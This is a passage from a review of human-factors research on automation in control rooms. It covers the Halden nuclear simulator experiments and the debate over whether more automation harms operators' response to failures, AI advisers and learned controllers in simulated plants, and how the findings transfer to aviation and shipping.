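The slow leak is the less automated scenario when automation is measured by number, but the more automated one when it is measured by time. Jamieson and Skraaning tried formulas of both kinds, combinations of the two, and separate scores for controllers, protections and programs. None matched the experts' grades, and they could give a scenario almost any grade by changing the formula. They wondered whether the degree of automation is an abstraction with no basis in reality.

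The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that researchers can compare versions of one aid in the same scenario, as the two controlled experiments did. They can do this even though a whole scenario, like a whole cockpit, has no natural scoring standard.

### Looking for crews who had lost track

A 2009 experiment on HAMBO, Halden's boiling water reactor simulator, should have revealed any tendency for high automation to put licensed operators out of the loop. The automation took the simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power and did the basic monitoring while everything worked. Operators stepped in when systems failed, and they had no experience of automation that ran a whole plant.

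To find out-of-the-loop events, Jamieson and Skraaning first searched the data for unusually low situation awareness and unusually poor task performance. A process expert could also press a button to mark when a crew seemed to lose track of the plant and when it caught up. Experts then reviewed the candidates using videos, simulator logs and debriefing interviews. They classed 17 as probable out-of-the-loop events and 127 as events in which the crew had stayed in the loop. After analyzing the 17 more closely, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent.

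The search could find only crews who stood out from the others. If the automation had slowed every crew by a minute, none would have looked unusual. The experiment varied displays, staffing and scenario complexity, but it had no group with less automation to reveal a general slowdown. Observers may also miss that a crew has lost track of the plant when nothing requires it to act. The study therefore provides some evidence against dramatic lapses but very little evidence about moderate ones.

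### Automated procedures at FITNESS

Both controlled experiments tested computerized procedure systems, software that shows operators the steps of a written procedure and may check or carry out some of them. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) lists their typical functions as keeping the operator's place in the procedure, checking that the operator has selected the correct component, doing calculations and offering only the steps that apply to the current situation.

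The first experiment used FITNESS, a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF, to compare three degrees of procedure automation. Participants finished routine work more efficiently with more automated procedures (F(2,10) = 6.80, p < 0.014). The researchers found no effect on performance during failures, on situation awareness or on workload.

The second number in brackets after F is ten, which implies six participants, because with three conditions and every participant working in all of them, that number is 2 × (participants − 1). With six people, a paired comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 1.4 times the standard deviation of participants' differences between those conditions. The routine benefit was large enough to detect, but the study would probably have missed a moderate harm during failures.

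Jamieson and Skraaning's talk describes the six participants inconsistently. At one point they suggested that the lack of effects might be due to participants being mostly engineers rather than licensed operators, but a later table lists the participants as licensed operators in a full-scope simulator. The first description is more likely to be right, because it is specific and weakens the speakers' own argument. If so, the experiment belongs with the student studies at least as much as with the professional ones.

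Participants also worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system. Anyone who ignored it worked at the same degree of automation in every condition, which would shrink any effect, good or bad.

### Eight licensed crews at Halden

The 2002 Halden experiment was stronger on most of these points. Eight crews of three licensed operators worked on HAMBO with a procedure system called COPMA. Each crew completed a manual condition and three conditions with increasing degrees of automation, and a relief valve stuck open in every scenario. Jamieson and Skraaning published their analysis in *Human Factors*, online in 2019 and in print in 2020. The test results come from their talk, and the p-values in the table are calculated from the F values.

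| Measure | Effect of more automation | F(3,63) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | None detected | | |
| Experts' score for task performance (OPAS) | None detected | | |
| Workload | None detected | | |
| Situation awareness (IPAQ) | Better | 2.68 | 0.054 |
| Operators' ratings of cooperation with the automation | Worse | 14.69 | < 0.001 |
| Operators' ratings of out-of-the-loop problems | Worse | 5.12 | 0.003 |

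With more automation, the crews' responses did not change detectably and their situation awareness scores went up, contrary to the routine-failure trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the trade-off may not apply to complex work, and warned designers against extending laboratory predictions to such work.

The rise in situation awareness carries much of this argument, and it is less secure than it looks. The published effect size is 0.30 (partial eta-squared, a measure of how much of the variation an effect explains once other sources are set aside), which is large. Jamieson and Skraaning noted that this figure belongs to a test for a steady rise across the four conditions. The overall test in the table implies a much smaller one:

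partial eta-squared = (3 × 2.68) ÷ (3 × 2.68 + 63) = 0.11

A test for a steady trend is legitimate here because the trade-off predicts one, though in the opposite direction. But the 24 operators worked in crews, and both tests treat them as independent.

The correction for crews described earlier can be applied roughly here. If the correlation within crews is 0.5, 24 operators provide only as much information as 12 independent ones, and each F value is about twice what it should be. Halving the values gives an overall F of 1.3 for situation awareness, 2.6 for the ratings of out-of-the-loop problems and 7.3 for the ratings of cooperation. With eight crews, the overall F has to exceed 3.07 to be significant at the 5% level, so only the ratings of cooperation would remain significant, and they support the opposing view. The trend test for situation awareness drops from about 9 to 4.5, below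 the required 5.6. The true correlation is unknown, so the calculation shows only that the result for situation awareness is fragile.

### The reply by Wickens and colleagues

Wickens and colleagues welcomed a study with real operators but said it was not a proper test of the trade-off. The experimenters had not planned it as one. Wickens and colleagues made five criticisms in their reply, and Endsley accepted all but the first in her commentary on the failure taxonomy.

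The relief valve stuck, but COPMA, the procedure system, kept working. According to Wickens and colleagues, a test of the trade-off requires the procedure system itself to fail, by disappearing, suggesting a wrong step or not mentioning a critical plant state. They thought a more automated aid might even help crews manage a plant fault, as long as the aid still worked.

Endsley disagreed, arguing that a plant fault that automation does not handle is typical of real automation failures. The taxonomy proposed in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* also counts such cases as automation failures. The disagreement is partly about how to define the term. But people could be good at noticing a jammed valve and bad at rejecting wrong advice, and the Halden experiment did not test how crews respond to wrong advice.

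Jamieson and Skraaning also changed their own classification. When they compared their experiment with the studies in the meta-analysis, they entered its null result for task performance under routine performance and left the column for loss of automation empty. In the later paper, they described the missing effect as one on failure performance. If the two entries describe the same result, even Jamieson and Skraaning found it hard to say whether a stuck valve tests routine or failure performance.

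The experiment did not measure routine performance. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that the paper itself acknowledges this. The omission limits what the experiment can show about the whole trade-off between routine performance and performance during failures. It matters less for the part that worries designers, performance during failures, because harm there would matter whatever happened in normal operation. But a routine measure would have provided a useful check. If COPMA had made no difference to routine work either, the likely explanation would be that crews barely used it.

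IPAQ asks which process parameters matter, so it may measure knowledge of the plant that a well-trained operator might have without looking at a display. That knowledge cannot by itself explain the upward trend, because every operator worked at all four degrees of automation and brought the same knowledge to each. The displays could explain it if the more automated versions of COPMA showed the crew the important parameters, since scores would then rise even if the crew understood the fault no better.

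Endsley added that operators rated eight parameters only after the scenario had ended, when they might already have worked out what had gone wrong. If so, the scores describe what crews eventually learned, and a late discovery counts the same as an early one. She also observed that the confidence intervals for the four conditions overlap heavily. This point is weak, because intervals around group averages can overlap even when each operator's scores change consistently across conditions.

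Jamieson and Skraaning defended IPAQ by arguing that it had responded to changes in the scenario and worked well in another Halden experiment, on teamwork. They later argued that no measure of situation awareness is sufficiently validated for process control, so calling one unvalidated is not very informative. That is a fair defence against the charge of carelessness, but it does not make the scores better evidence of what operators knew when the valve stuck.

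The operators' own ratings fitted the trade-off. With more automation, crews reported worse cooperation with the system and more out-of-the-loop problems. Wickens and colleagues thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had discounted these ratings because the ratings did not fit their argument. Loft suggested that the operators, although they coped during the experiment, may have sensed that the more automated versions left them too little spare capacity for a sudden extra demand.

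The ratings give some support to the trade-off, although the paper states that the results give none. But ratings are subjective, and operators may dislike software that takes over their steps for reasons unrelated to safety. The operators reported losing track, but this did not measurably slow them down. A crew that feels out of the loop may also compensate by paying closer attention, in which case performance would hold up until the crew was tired or busy.

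An experiment with eight crews has little statistical power. Wickens and colleagues argued that anyone who claims an effect is absent has to show that the experiment could have found it. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning replied that they saw no logical reason to dismiss a null result as uninformative, and they kept their sceptical conclusions about complex work. They suspected that effects outside the laboratory are trivially small. They had also argued that their methods closely resembled those of other Halden experiments that did find the expected effects.

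That comparison helps only if the effects are of similar size. They showed one result from Halden on how well operators in different roles understood the process with and without a handheld device (F(3,32) = 9.26, partial eta-squared 0.46). A small experiment can easily detect an effect that large.

### What eight crews could have shown

The missing calculation is simple enough to do roughly. Suppose crews' response times vary with a standard deviation of 60 seconds, and a crew that is slow in one condition tends to be slow in another, with a correlation of 0.5. The difference between a crew's times in two conditions then also has a standard deviation of 60 seconds. The smallest true difference that a paired t-test has an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% level is:

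smallest difference ≈ 1.16 × 60 = 69 seconds, for eight crews

The factor 1.16 falls as the number of crews rises. A test for a steady trend over all four conditions is slightly more sensitive and can detect a difference of 66 seconds between the lowest and highest degrees of automation. If the correlation were zero, which is possible because each crew faced a different stuck valve every time, the paired comparison would need a difference of 98 seconds.

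In the 2012 AutoCAMS experiment, students who had used the acting aid controlled the gas about 0.7 standard deviations worse afterwards than the other students did. The same effect among crews would be a delay of about 42 seconds. With eight crews, the Halden experiment would have had roughly a 40% chance of detecting an effect that large.

Loft recommended Bayesian tests for this problem, both in new experiments and in reanalyses of the old data. An ordinary significance test can fail to reject the hypothesis of no difference, but it cannot provide evidence for it. A Bayes factor can provide evidence for either of two hypotheses because it compares how well they predict the data. On the scale Loft quoted, a factor above 3 is weak evidence, above 5 moderate and above 10 strong.

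This method would help with reporting, but it can't make up for having too few crews. The last column of the table gives the Bayes factor for "no difference" in the most favourable case, when the crews' average times in the two conditions are exactly equal. It makes the common default assumption that any real difference has an even chance of being larger than 0.7 standard deviations.

| Crews | Smallest difference with an 80% chance of detection | Largest possible Bayes factor for no difference |
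|---|---|---|
| 6 | 86 seconds | 2.7 |
| 8 | 69 seconds | 3.0 |
| 16 | 45 seconds | 3.9 |
| 34 | 30 seconds | 5.4 |
| 199 | 12 seconds | 12.6 |

Eight crews with identical averages would only just reach the threshold for weak evidence. Strong evidence would take more than 120 crews. These numbers depend on the assumed likely size of the effect, and an experimenter who expected only large effects could reach a conclusion with fewer crews.

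Small samples also affect the other professional studies on which Jamieson and Skraaning relied. Three of them received a tau of zero for at least one kind of performance in the meta-analysis, and Endsley reexamined their results. A drone-routing study had six participants, who tended to be slower with more automation when it was unreliable (p = 0.16). A scheduling study had three people per condition, and the most automated condition tended to be worst (p = 0.07). In the third study, 20 air traffic controllers did better with a working aid than without one (p = 0.01) and tended to do worse with an unreliable aid than by hand (p = 0.14).

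All three trends are in the direction the trade-off predicts, which is some evidence for it. But Endsley picked out the results that favoured her case, and only the air traffic controllers were doing their own job. The trends are not significant, so they don't demonstrate the trade-off, though the zeros don't show that there was no effect either.

Endsley also argued that automation only makes out-of-the-loop failures more likely, so a single experiment in which they do not appear does not refute the trade-off. This is correct, but it also makes the claim harder to test. The claim remains open to doubt, and testing it requires larger experiments. She cited a list of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents, 58% of which involved operators who were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. Accident records like these show that professionals can lose track of their automation,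 but not whether they do so more often when the automation does more.

### The task may have mattered more than the people

The Halden crews differed from the students in the laboratory in their training, their simulator and their work, and the experiment cannot show which of these differences mattered. Jamieson and Skraaning stressed the complexity of the work and the crews' expertise, while Endsley pointed to the kind of task. In earlier experiments, high automation did more harm when people had to steer something continuously or line up a series of future actions, and when other jobs competed for their attention. The Halden crews worked through a checklist and had no competing task.

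The AutoCAMS results fit this explanation, because the students had side tasks and the acting aid seemed to harm their manual control but not their diagnosis. COPMA automated the steps of a procedure, so the crews may have had no fine manual skill to lose. If the explanation is right, licensed crews could show the trade-off too if they had to control a level by hand while answering the telephone. Nobody has established this, but it would be easier to test than the effect of expertise, because an experimenter can add a side task to an existing scenario.

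Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based versions of emergency procedures for a nuclear plant. With the more automated versions, operators performed better and reported less mental workload, but had lower situation awareness. These results fit the trade-off but conflict with the Halden scores. The conflict could equally come from differences in how awareness was measured or in the operators.

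### Showing operators what the automation is doing

If automation harms performance by hiding the process, displays that show what the automation is doing should help. Researchers call this automation transparency, but "transparency" has two opposite meanings. Skraaning and colleagues distinguish "seeing into" automation, where the operator can observe its goals, actions and effects, from "seeing through" it, where it works so smoothly that the operator deals with the task as if the automation weren't there.

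In the tank example, a controller that camouflages a leak, in Bainbridge's term, is transparent in the second sense, because the operator sees a steady level but not the automation. A controller that was transparent in the first sense would display a message that it is letting in 14 litres per second to hold a level that normally needs 10. Skraaning and colleagues write that the developers of the 737 MAX software deliberately designed it for pilots to see through.

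*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments on displays that show operators what automation is doing, all with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. In two of them, the displays showed what interlocks, controllers, limitations, protections and automatic programs were doing to individual components, and the crews benefited. In the other, procedure automation took control of plant operations and had its own displays to show its activity, and crews did not show the same benefits.

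One possible reason is that the two kinds of display provide different information. A display of the level controller's effort gives a clue about the plant, because the extra 4 litres per second must be going somewhere. A display that shows an automatic procedure at step 12 of 30 describes the software but may not show whether step 11 worked. If this explanation is right, displays for procedure automation should show the plant's expected and actual responses side by side. The experiments did not test this explanation, and the failure to replicate could also be due to the small number of crews in most such studies.

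The result is also relevant to the dispute over the trade-off. Endsley thought that COPMA might have shown its workings so well that no out-of-the-loop problem arose. In Skraaning and Jamieson's experiment on procedure automation, showing the automation's activity brought no reliable benefit. This makes Endsley's explanation for the null result less likely, though the two systems may have differed.

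Wickens was more optimistic about transparency. In a 2021 talk for NASA, he restated the trade-off and added that transparency can support situation awareness and so reduce the problems that follow a failure. The best-known model of how to provide transparency, which US military researchers developed for intelligent software agents, has mixed support. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed its tests and found that task performance improved in some and not in others, that effects on workload were mostly weak, and that trust sometimes rose as predicted. The model's developers were inconsistent in their own displays about which information belonged at which level of the model, so it is hard to tell what the successful tests confirmed.

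### Which conclusions hold, and the test that is missing

Jamieson and Skraaning's warning to designers is justified. The 2014 meta-analysis had almost no results from professionals, and their own experiment did not provide the missing support. A control room designer who expects crews to be slower with a more automated procedure system is extrapolating from students. The evidence does not support Jamieson and Skraaning's stronger claim that the trade-off is absent in complex work. Their experiment could have missed an effect as large as the laboratory one, and its situation awareness result depends on a debatable measure and an analysis that ignores crews. The operators also said that more automation left them further out of the loop.

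The critics have not shown that the trade-off applies to licensed crews. Their objections explain how it could exist and go undetected, which is a reason to run a better experiment.

Such an experiment would make the procedure system itself fail, for example by marking a step as complete when the valve has not moved. A crew can experience its first failure only once, so separate groups of crews would work with and without the automation. Suppose 10% of crews without it and 40% of crews with it fail to notice. Detecting that difference with 80% probability takes about 32 crews in each group, or 192 licensed operators in total, with three per crew. Testing operators one at a time would take only 64 people, but no colleague could catch an error.

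Halden's newer experiments with single operators on a simulated small modular reactor come closer to this design. Their stated aim is to find out whether such failures cause operators difficulty at all before testing remedies. *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) gives an economic reason for more such work, namely that developers of advanced reactors have to consider more automation than existing plants use. Several laboratories could also run the same scenario with the same measures and pool their crews. A group of eight, too small to give a clear result alone, would then be a quarter of one group in the larger experiment.

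## Learned controllers and AI advisers in simulated control rooms

The aids in the experiments so far gave answers that engineers or experimenters had written in advance. Newer aids contain a trained model, a program whose internal settings an algorithm has adjusted until its outputs fit a set of examples. Some of these models advise the operator, and others control the plant.

### How a trained model goes wrong

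Suppose a model is trained to detect leaks in the tank's two pipes. The pump normally draws 5 litres per second through each pipe. In every training example, the leaking pipe took in more liquid from the tank than the intact one, so the model learned to report a leak in whichever pipe takes in more. Maintenance staff then throttle pipe B, and the pump now draws 8 litres per second through pipe A and 2 through pipe B. When pipe B cracks and loses 4 litres per second, it takes in 6. Pipe A still takes in 8, so the model wrongly reports a leak in pipe A.

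No meter, valve or computer has failed, so there is no fault signal. Any confidence score the model displays may well be high, because readings of 8 and 6 resemble the 9 and 5 of an ordinary leak in pipe A. Only someone who compares the meters at both ends of each pipe will see that pipe A is sound.

Rule-based aids can also give wrong advice, and many students using AutoCAMS followed it. In that work, the experimenters chose both the fault and the wrong advice. With a trained model, experimenters first have to find out where it makes mistakes, and its output may change each time the participant moves a valve.

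### Staging a model's errors

One solution is to replay recorded errors. Before the session, the experimenter runs the model on simulated leaks and keeps the ones it misdiagnoses. If it is wrong 2% of the time, 1,000 leaks will produce about 20 wrong diagnoses. Every participant can then see the same real error. Because the recording cannot respond to what participants do, replay suits a single diagnosis better than continuous advice or control.

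Another way to elicit model errors is to move the plant outside the model's training data, as throttling pipe B does, and let the model run live so that its advice responds to the participant's actions. Participants may then see different errors, or none, so the experimenter needs pilot runs and a log of everything the model displayed. An unusual plant is also harder to operate and may make participants more wary, so a comparison group should operate the plant with the pipe throttled but without the model.

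Experimenters can also write the advice themselves and present it as the model's. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a medical study whose method would work in a control room, gave each participant nine correct recommendations and three wrong ones. The wrong ones concerned treatments that a statistical model had rated as borderline, which made the mistakes look realistic. For the tank, the equivalent would be misdiagnosing small leaks, where the meters barely disagree.

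*Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) used a finer mixture of suggestions, in which five of every eight were the best available, two were second-rate and one was the worst. Such frequent errors give researchers plenty of data on how people use an adviser they know to be imperfect, but they are poorly suited to studying the first failure. If the order were random, about two in three participants would get a flawed suggestion within the first two, before they had much reason to trust the adviser.

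Simulator studies can also vary how confident the adviser appears. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants worked through 30 problems with an adviser whose confidence either matched its accuracy or exceeded it. They gave their own answer before seeing the advice, so the researchers could count how often they switched to a wrong suggestion. In a control room, this procedure would change the task, because committing to a diagnosis before seeing the advice requires the thinking that complacent operators skip.

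### Advice in a simulated formaldehyde plant

The largest of the control-room experiments used a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and analysed data from 87. One group had no support. A second had an alarm system that filtered out unimportant alarms, a third also had procedures on screen, and a fourth had an AI adviser as well. Comparing the last two groups, of 21 people each, isolates the effect of the adviser.

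Everyone faced three faults:

- The automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, and participants had to set the nitrogen flow by hand.
- The main nitrogen supply failed, and participants had to switch to a slow backup and reduce the pump's power meanwhile.
- Temperature control failed in the heat recovery section. Only a field worker could repair it, so participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes during a flood of alarms.

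| Effect of adding the adviser | Pressure control | Nitrogen supply | Temperature control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Shorter (p < 0.001) | Shorter (p < 0.001) | No clear difference (p = 0.15) |
| Recovery time | Shorter (p < 0.001) | Shorter (p < 0.001) | Not measured |
| Number of alarms | Fewer (p < 0.001) | Fewer (p = 0.008) | No clear difference (p = 0.39) |
| Severity of the outcome | No difference (p = 1) | Better (p = 0.004) | No clear difference (p = 0.28) |
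| Error rate | No difference (p = 1) | No difference (p = 1) | No clear difference (p = 0.18) |

The adviser clearly helped with the two simpler faults, but part of the gain in speed came from the software. It could warn of a fault before the first alarm, and the researchers timed reactions from the start of the fault, so an earlier warning shortened the operator's recorded reaction time.

The adviser made little difference in the alarm flood, when operators most need help. Of the ten measures the researchers compared there, only the number of alarms participants acknowledged differed significantly. If the measures were independent, at least one of the ten would differ significantly by chance about 40% of the time. Filtering the alarms seems to have been more useful. The group with filtered alarms made fewer errors in this scenario than the group with no support (p = 0.034).

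Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, had already compared people with and without the adviser on the same simulator. The two papers share six authors, the same three faults and probably many of the participants, so they are not independent evidence. According to the earlier paper, a probability model that engineers built from expert knowledge identifies the fault and picks the relevant step of the procedure. If that step involves setting a valve, a second model recommends the exact value. The second model learned by trial and error, with a reward for keeping the plant near its targets (reinforcement learning). The screen shows the recommended value only if it falls within a range that the first model allows.

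This check is sensible, and it limits which errors could reach an operator. It would block a valve setting far outside the permitted range, but it would not help if the first model identified the wrong fault, because the range would then be for the wrong fault too.

With the adviser, participants were faster, set the valves more accurately and reported less workload. But they scored lower on overall performance and on two questionnaires about situation awareness. Abbas and colleagues mention increased awareness in their abstract but report a decrease in their analysis. The scores are hard to interpret because the paper uses an unusual version of the SART formula, in which a lower score could mean that people had more spare capacity. The averages also combine all three faults, so they cannot show whether awareness fell mainly in the alarm flood.

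In these scenarios, the plant or its ordinary controllers failed, but the adviser never did. Abbas and colleagues assumed that the recommended settings were optimal and scored participants in the adviser group by how far they departed from them. Larger departures went with slower recovery and worse outcomes, as expected when the advice is right. If the advice were wrong, participants who followed it into an accident would score better than those who rejected it.

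Eye tracking showed that some participants looked only at the adviser's suggestions, some relied on the written procedures, and others compared the two. Abbas and colleagues present these as individual styles of working, but the differences also suggest that some participants would have been better than others at catching a wrong recommendation. Including one would have let the study test for complacency.

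### Taking over from a controller that makes wrong decisions

An air separation plant cools air until it liquefies and distils it into oxygen, nitrogen and argon. When a steelworks needs more oxygen, many flows have to change together. Changing the output by 5% within 20 minutes typically takes an operator 80 to 100 actions, so a plant in Nanjing automated the job with a controller. Every 30 seconds, the controller uses a model fitted to plant data to predict the effects of possible adjustments and chooses the best ones. If the model no longer matches the plant, the controller can go wrong in the same way as a neural network, although it is not one.

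*Shadow operator* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs a serious accident caused by a controller, using the plant's records. After an engineer's calibration, an important reading was about 2.6% too low, so the controller made the wrong adjustments. The operators left it on until an alarm sounded. They then controlled the plant manually, but slowly and inefficiently, and conditions got worse. The accident lasted six hours and disrupted steel production. The sequence closely resembles the one Bainbridge described, in which operators lack both skill and understanding when they take over.

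Yang and colleagues then built a training simulator in which the controller goes wrong on purpose, in three ways:

- They give it a wrong model of the plant, so it aims for the wrong targets.
- They change the limits on how fast it may move each valve, so the flows no longer change together.
- They give it a false reading, as in the accident.

One advantage of this method over replay is that the controller keeps calculating, so its wrong decisions respond to the plant and the operator. The experimenter also knows exactly what is wrong and when it started.

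The experiment had only two participants, novices with similar initial skill. One practised load changes with the software as instructor, the other with the plant's chief operator. In their last six manual-control examinations, the software-trained novice averaged 91.7 points out of 100 and the other averaged 85.3. They then supervised three load changes in which the controller made wrong decisions. The software-trained novice took over earlier and scored higher each time.

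Neither of them took over sooner than 114 seconds after the wrong decision. Much of this delay may come from the plant rather than the operator, since a bad adjustment takes time to show in a plant that responds slowly. As with the wrong leak report in the tank example, timing should start when the operator could first have seen the problem.

The comparison had only one person per training method, so it cannot separate the effect of the method from differences between people. Even with a larger sample, someone who distrusted the controller completely would have looked like the best supervisor, because the controller went wrong in all three test runs. A fair test would include runs in which the controller is right and count unnecessary takeovers as well as late ones. The training mode has a similar problem because it picks at random from nine faulty modes and one normal mode. If all ten are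 equally likely, a trainee who always takes over will be right nine times in ten.

### Poor advice for a power-grid operator

*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of an early version of a neural-network adviser in a replica control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The adviser recommended how to keep a power grid within its limits after the loss of a line or transformer. One experienced participant worked through each of seven scenarios with and without the advice, over three part-days. The order varied, and the two versions of a scenario were never run on the same day.

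The adviser did perform badly here, although nobody had planned it. It too often recommended cutting off customers, which operators treat as a last resort, and never suggested common remedies such as starting an idle power plant. It also identified grid locations by number, while operators know them by name. The participant solved every scenario without cutting off customers.

The participant's trust in the adviser's reliability and competence fell quickly after the first scenario. In five of the seven scenarios, average trust in the adviser was between 1.7 and 2.3 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the written procedures. Rather than over-relying on the advice, the participant often ignored it and said that interpreting it took longer than solving the problem without it. Working with the adviser took about 17% longer on average, excluding one scenario that the participant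 solved from memory.

Wenskovitch and colleagues argue that the adviser sometimes helped even though the participant distrusted it. In one scenario, the final solution disturbed the grid about half as much with the adviser as without it. But the participant had already solved that scenario without it, so practice could explain the improvement.

The study also shows why errors that researchers do not stage are hard to analyse. A grid problem often has several acceptable solutions, so the researchers had no list of wrong recommendations and could not count commission errors. They could describe only what the participant thought of the advice, which was the aim of this pilot study.

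### Wrong advice from a model that is usually right

None of these studies tested the situation the AutoCAMS students faced, in which a wrong diagnosis followed a series of correct ones. The formaldehyde adviser was never wrong, the grid adviser performed too poorly to gain trust, and the air-separation trainees had reason to expect trouble.

Experiments on other kinds of decisions give some idea of what might happen. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the advice was wrong in a quarter of the trials, and the researchers compared plainer and richer ways of presenting it:

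| Share of trials | Plainest interface | Richest interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice that participants followed | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice that participants overrode | 43.8% | 35.4% |

Overall, participants used the advice appropriately in about 62% of trials with the plainest interface and 67% with the richest. This average favors the richer interface, but that interface did not help people reject wrong advice and may have made them worse at it. They overrode wrong advice eight points less often with the richer interface, though the change was not statistically reliable and may be chance. The average would hide this problem even more in a plant where the model is almost always right.

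Length of use may also matter. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) summarizes its authors' own experiments, in which people over-relied on recommendations more often with repeated use, and especially when decisions were difficult. This conflicts with the AutoCAMS finding that 20 correct diagnoses did no more harm than five. The tasks were very different, so it isn't clear which result would apply to a control room. The formaldehyde scenarios, at 15 to 18 minutes each, were too short to tell.

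Researchers could run the missing experiment on the formaldehyde simulator. Participants would use the adviser for several sessions, then face a fault that the first model misclassifies as another. A comparison group with procedures but no adviser would face the same fault. With the failure rates assumed earlier for licensed crews, 10% without the aid and 40% with it, groups of 21 would have only about a 60% chance of showing a significant difference, so the researchers would need larger groups than last time.

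### Language-model assistants

Researchers have begun to connect language models, which answer questions in ordinary sentences, to plant data. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes one that receives readings from a reactor test rig. From 31 simultaneous measurements, the model attributed zero power to fully inserted control rods rather than equipment failure. It also flagged impossible readings, such as negative flows. The paper concludes that such a model can improve operators' decisions and reduce their mental load. The model must answer correctly for that to happen, but its correct answers don't show what operators do with them, or with a wrong one.

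In other work, a model takes the operator's place. In *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a model to control a reactor and evaluated it in a simulator. In *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026), language models play the members of a control-room crew to produce data for human reliability analysis. Another language model acts as moderator and corrects them in private messages that do not appear in the record. Experimenters might use such a crew to rehearse a scenario before they bring in operators, but its behavior is weak evidence of how real crews lapse because it depends partly on the hidden corrections.

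A conversational assistant would also make errors harder to stage. Replay fails as soon as the operator asks a question that the recording does not cover. Yang and colleagues' third method, the false reading, should work better. The experimenter could swap the labels of the tank's two pipes in the data that the assistant receives and leave the operator's displays correct. When pipe B cracks, the assistant would report a leak in pipe A. If the operator asked for evidence, it would quote 9 litres per second going in and 5 coming out, and it would give the same numbers if asked again. The operator could find the error only by opening the meters.

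## How far the findings hold in aviation and shipping

Pilots, air traffic controllers and ships' officers also supervise automatic systems and take over when these fail. Saying that a process-control finding holds for their work could mean that the same effect appears (for example, that pilots follow wrong advice as the AutoCAMS students did), that the effect is of similar size, or that the same remedy works. Each claim needs its own evidence. Pilots might make the students' mistake just as often but gain nothing from the training that helped the students, because it teaches a check that takes longer than a pilot has.

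### How the work differs

| | Plant control room | Cockpit | Air traffic control position | Ship's bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Minutes to hours | Seconds near the ground, often much longer in cruise | A few minutes before two aircraft come too close | Minutes in open water, less in a channel |
| Speed of the process | Mostly slow | Fast | Fast aircraft, but predictable paths | Slow to turn and to stop |
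| Crew | Several people in one room | Two pilots | One or two controllers | Often one officer, with the captain on call |
| Procedures | Detailed steps for emergencies | Checklists for known faults | Rules on separation, with the solution left to the controller | Collision rules, with much left to judgement |
| Safe state | Shutdown, though a reactor still needs cooling | None until the aircraft has landed | None, but a change of altitude separates a pair of aircraft | Slowing down or stopping, if the water is open |

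The AutoCAMS students with a diagnostic aid took 28 seconds on average to order a repair. An airliner on final approach, descending at about 700 feet per minute, loses about 330 feet in that time.

People are likely to follow wrong advice in all four settings, because this requires only that the aid is usually right and that the evidence takes some effort to check. The error is likely to be most common where people have the least time to check. Loss of manual skill is likely to matter most in the cockpit, where a pilot who loses the autopilot has to steer continuously. An air traffic controller who loses a conflict-detection aid has to notice the conflict without help, but can resolve it with a single instruction to climb.

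Ships are more like process plants than aircraft are. Ships and plants both respond slowly, so a fault can develop for many minutes before anything looks wrong. Experiments that test one student at a time are also closer to the work of an officer alone on a night watch than to that of a nuclear crew, because neither the student nor the officer has a colleague to catch a mistake.

Findings about remedies will probably transfer least well to aviation and shipping. Plant operators who don't understand a fault can often shut the process down, but a flight crew cannot do the same in the air. A ship's officer in mid-ocean has time to open every relevant reading before accepting advice, unlike a pilot about to land.

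### Which findings carried over

"Reproduced" in this table means only that the same effect appeared. Few of the experiments measured its size in a way that allows a comparison with process control.

| Finding from process control | Result in aviation or shipping |
|---|---|
| People act on wrong automated advice | Reproduced with pilots |
| People check automation less when other tasks compete for their attention | Reproduced with students and, in less detail, with pilots |
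| People take over less well when a more automated aid fails | Reproduced only with students |
| Aids that do more of the work do not cause more wrong actions | Contradicted with pilots and maritime students |
| In a simulator, operators catch gradual faults as quickly as sudden ones | Contradicted with pilots |
| Warnings do little to prevent over-reliance | Contradicted with cadets and ships' officers, but only for half an hour |
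| Practice with one kind of failure does not protect against another | Unsettled, after one small experiment with private pilots |

### Controlling or monitoring

Bainbridge argued that people who only monitor a process lose track of it. In the 1970s, two research groups tested whether people detect failures better when they control a system themselves or when they watch automation control it. The two groups got opposite results, which *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) presents together.

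Ephrath and Curry (1977) had 15 professional pilots land a simulated aircraft with no view outside. The pilots flew entirely by hand, left everything to the autopilot, or controlled either the sideways or the up-and-down movement while the autopilot did the rest. They took longer to detect faults in movements they were controlling by hand than in those the autopilot controlled. The only faults they missed completely were in movements under manual control.

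Kessel and Wickens (1978) used a simpler task, in which people followed a moving target on a screen and pulled a trigger when the system began to respond differently. Those who were steering detected the change faster and more accurately than those who watched the automation steer. Kessel and Wickens suspected that people felt the change through the joystick. They repeated the test with a joystick that had no resistance, and detection did not get worse.

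Rouse (1981) proposed that controlling a system helps people detect faults if it gives them clues and leaves them enough attention to use them. Otherwise, controlling the system only adds to their workload. A pilot landing in gusty wind without being able to see the runway has little attention to spare, unlike someone following a target on a screen.

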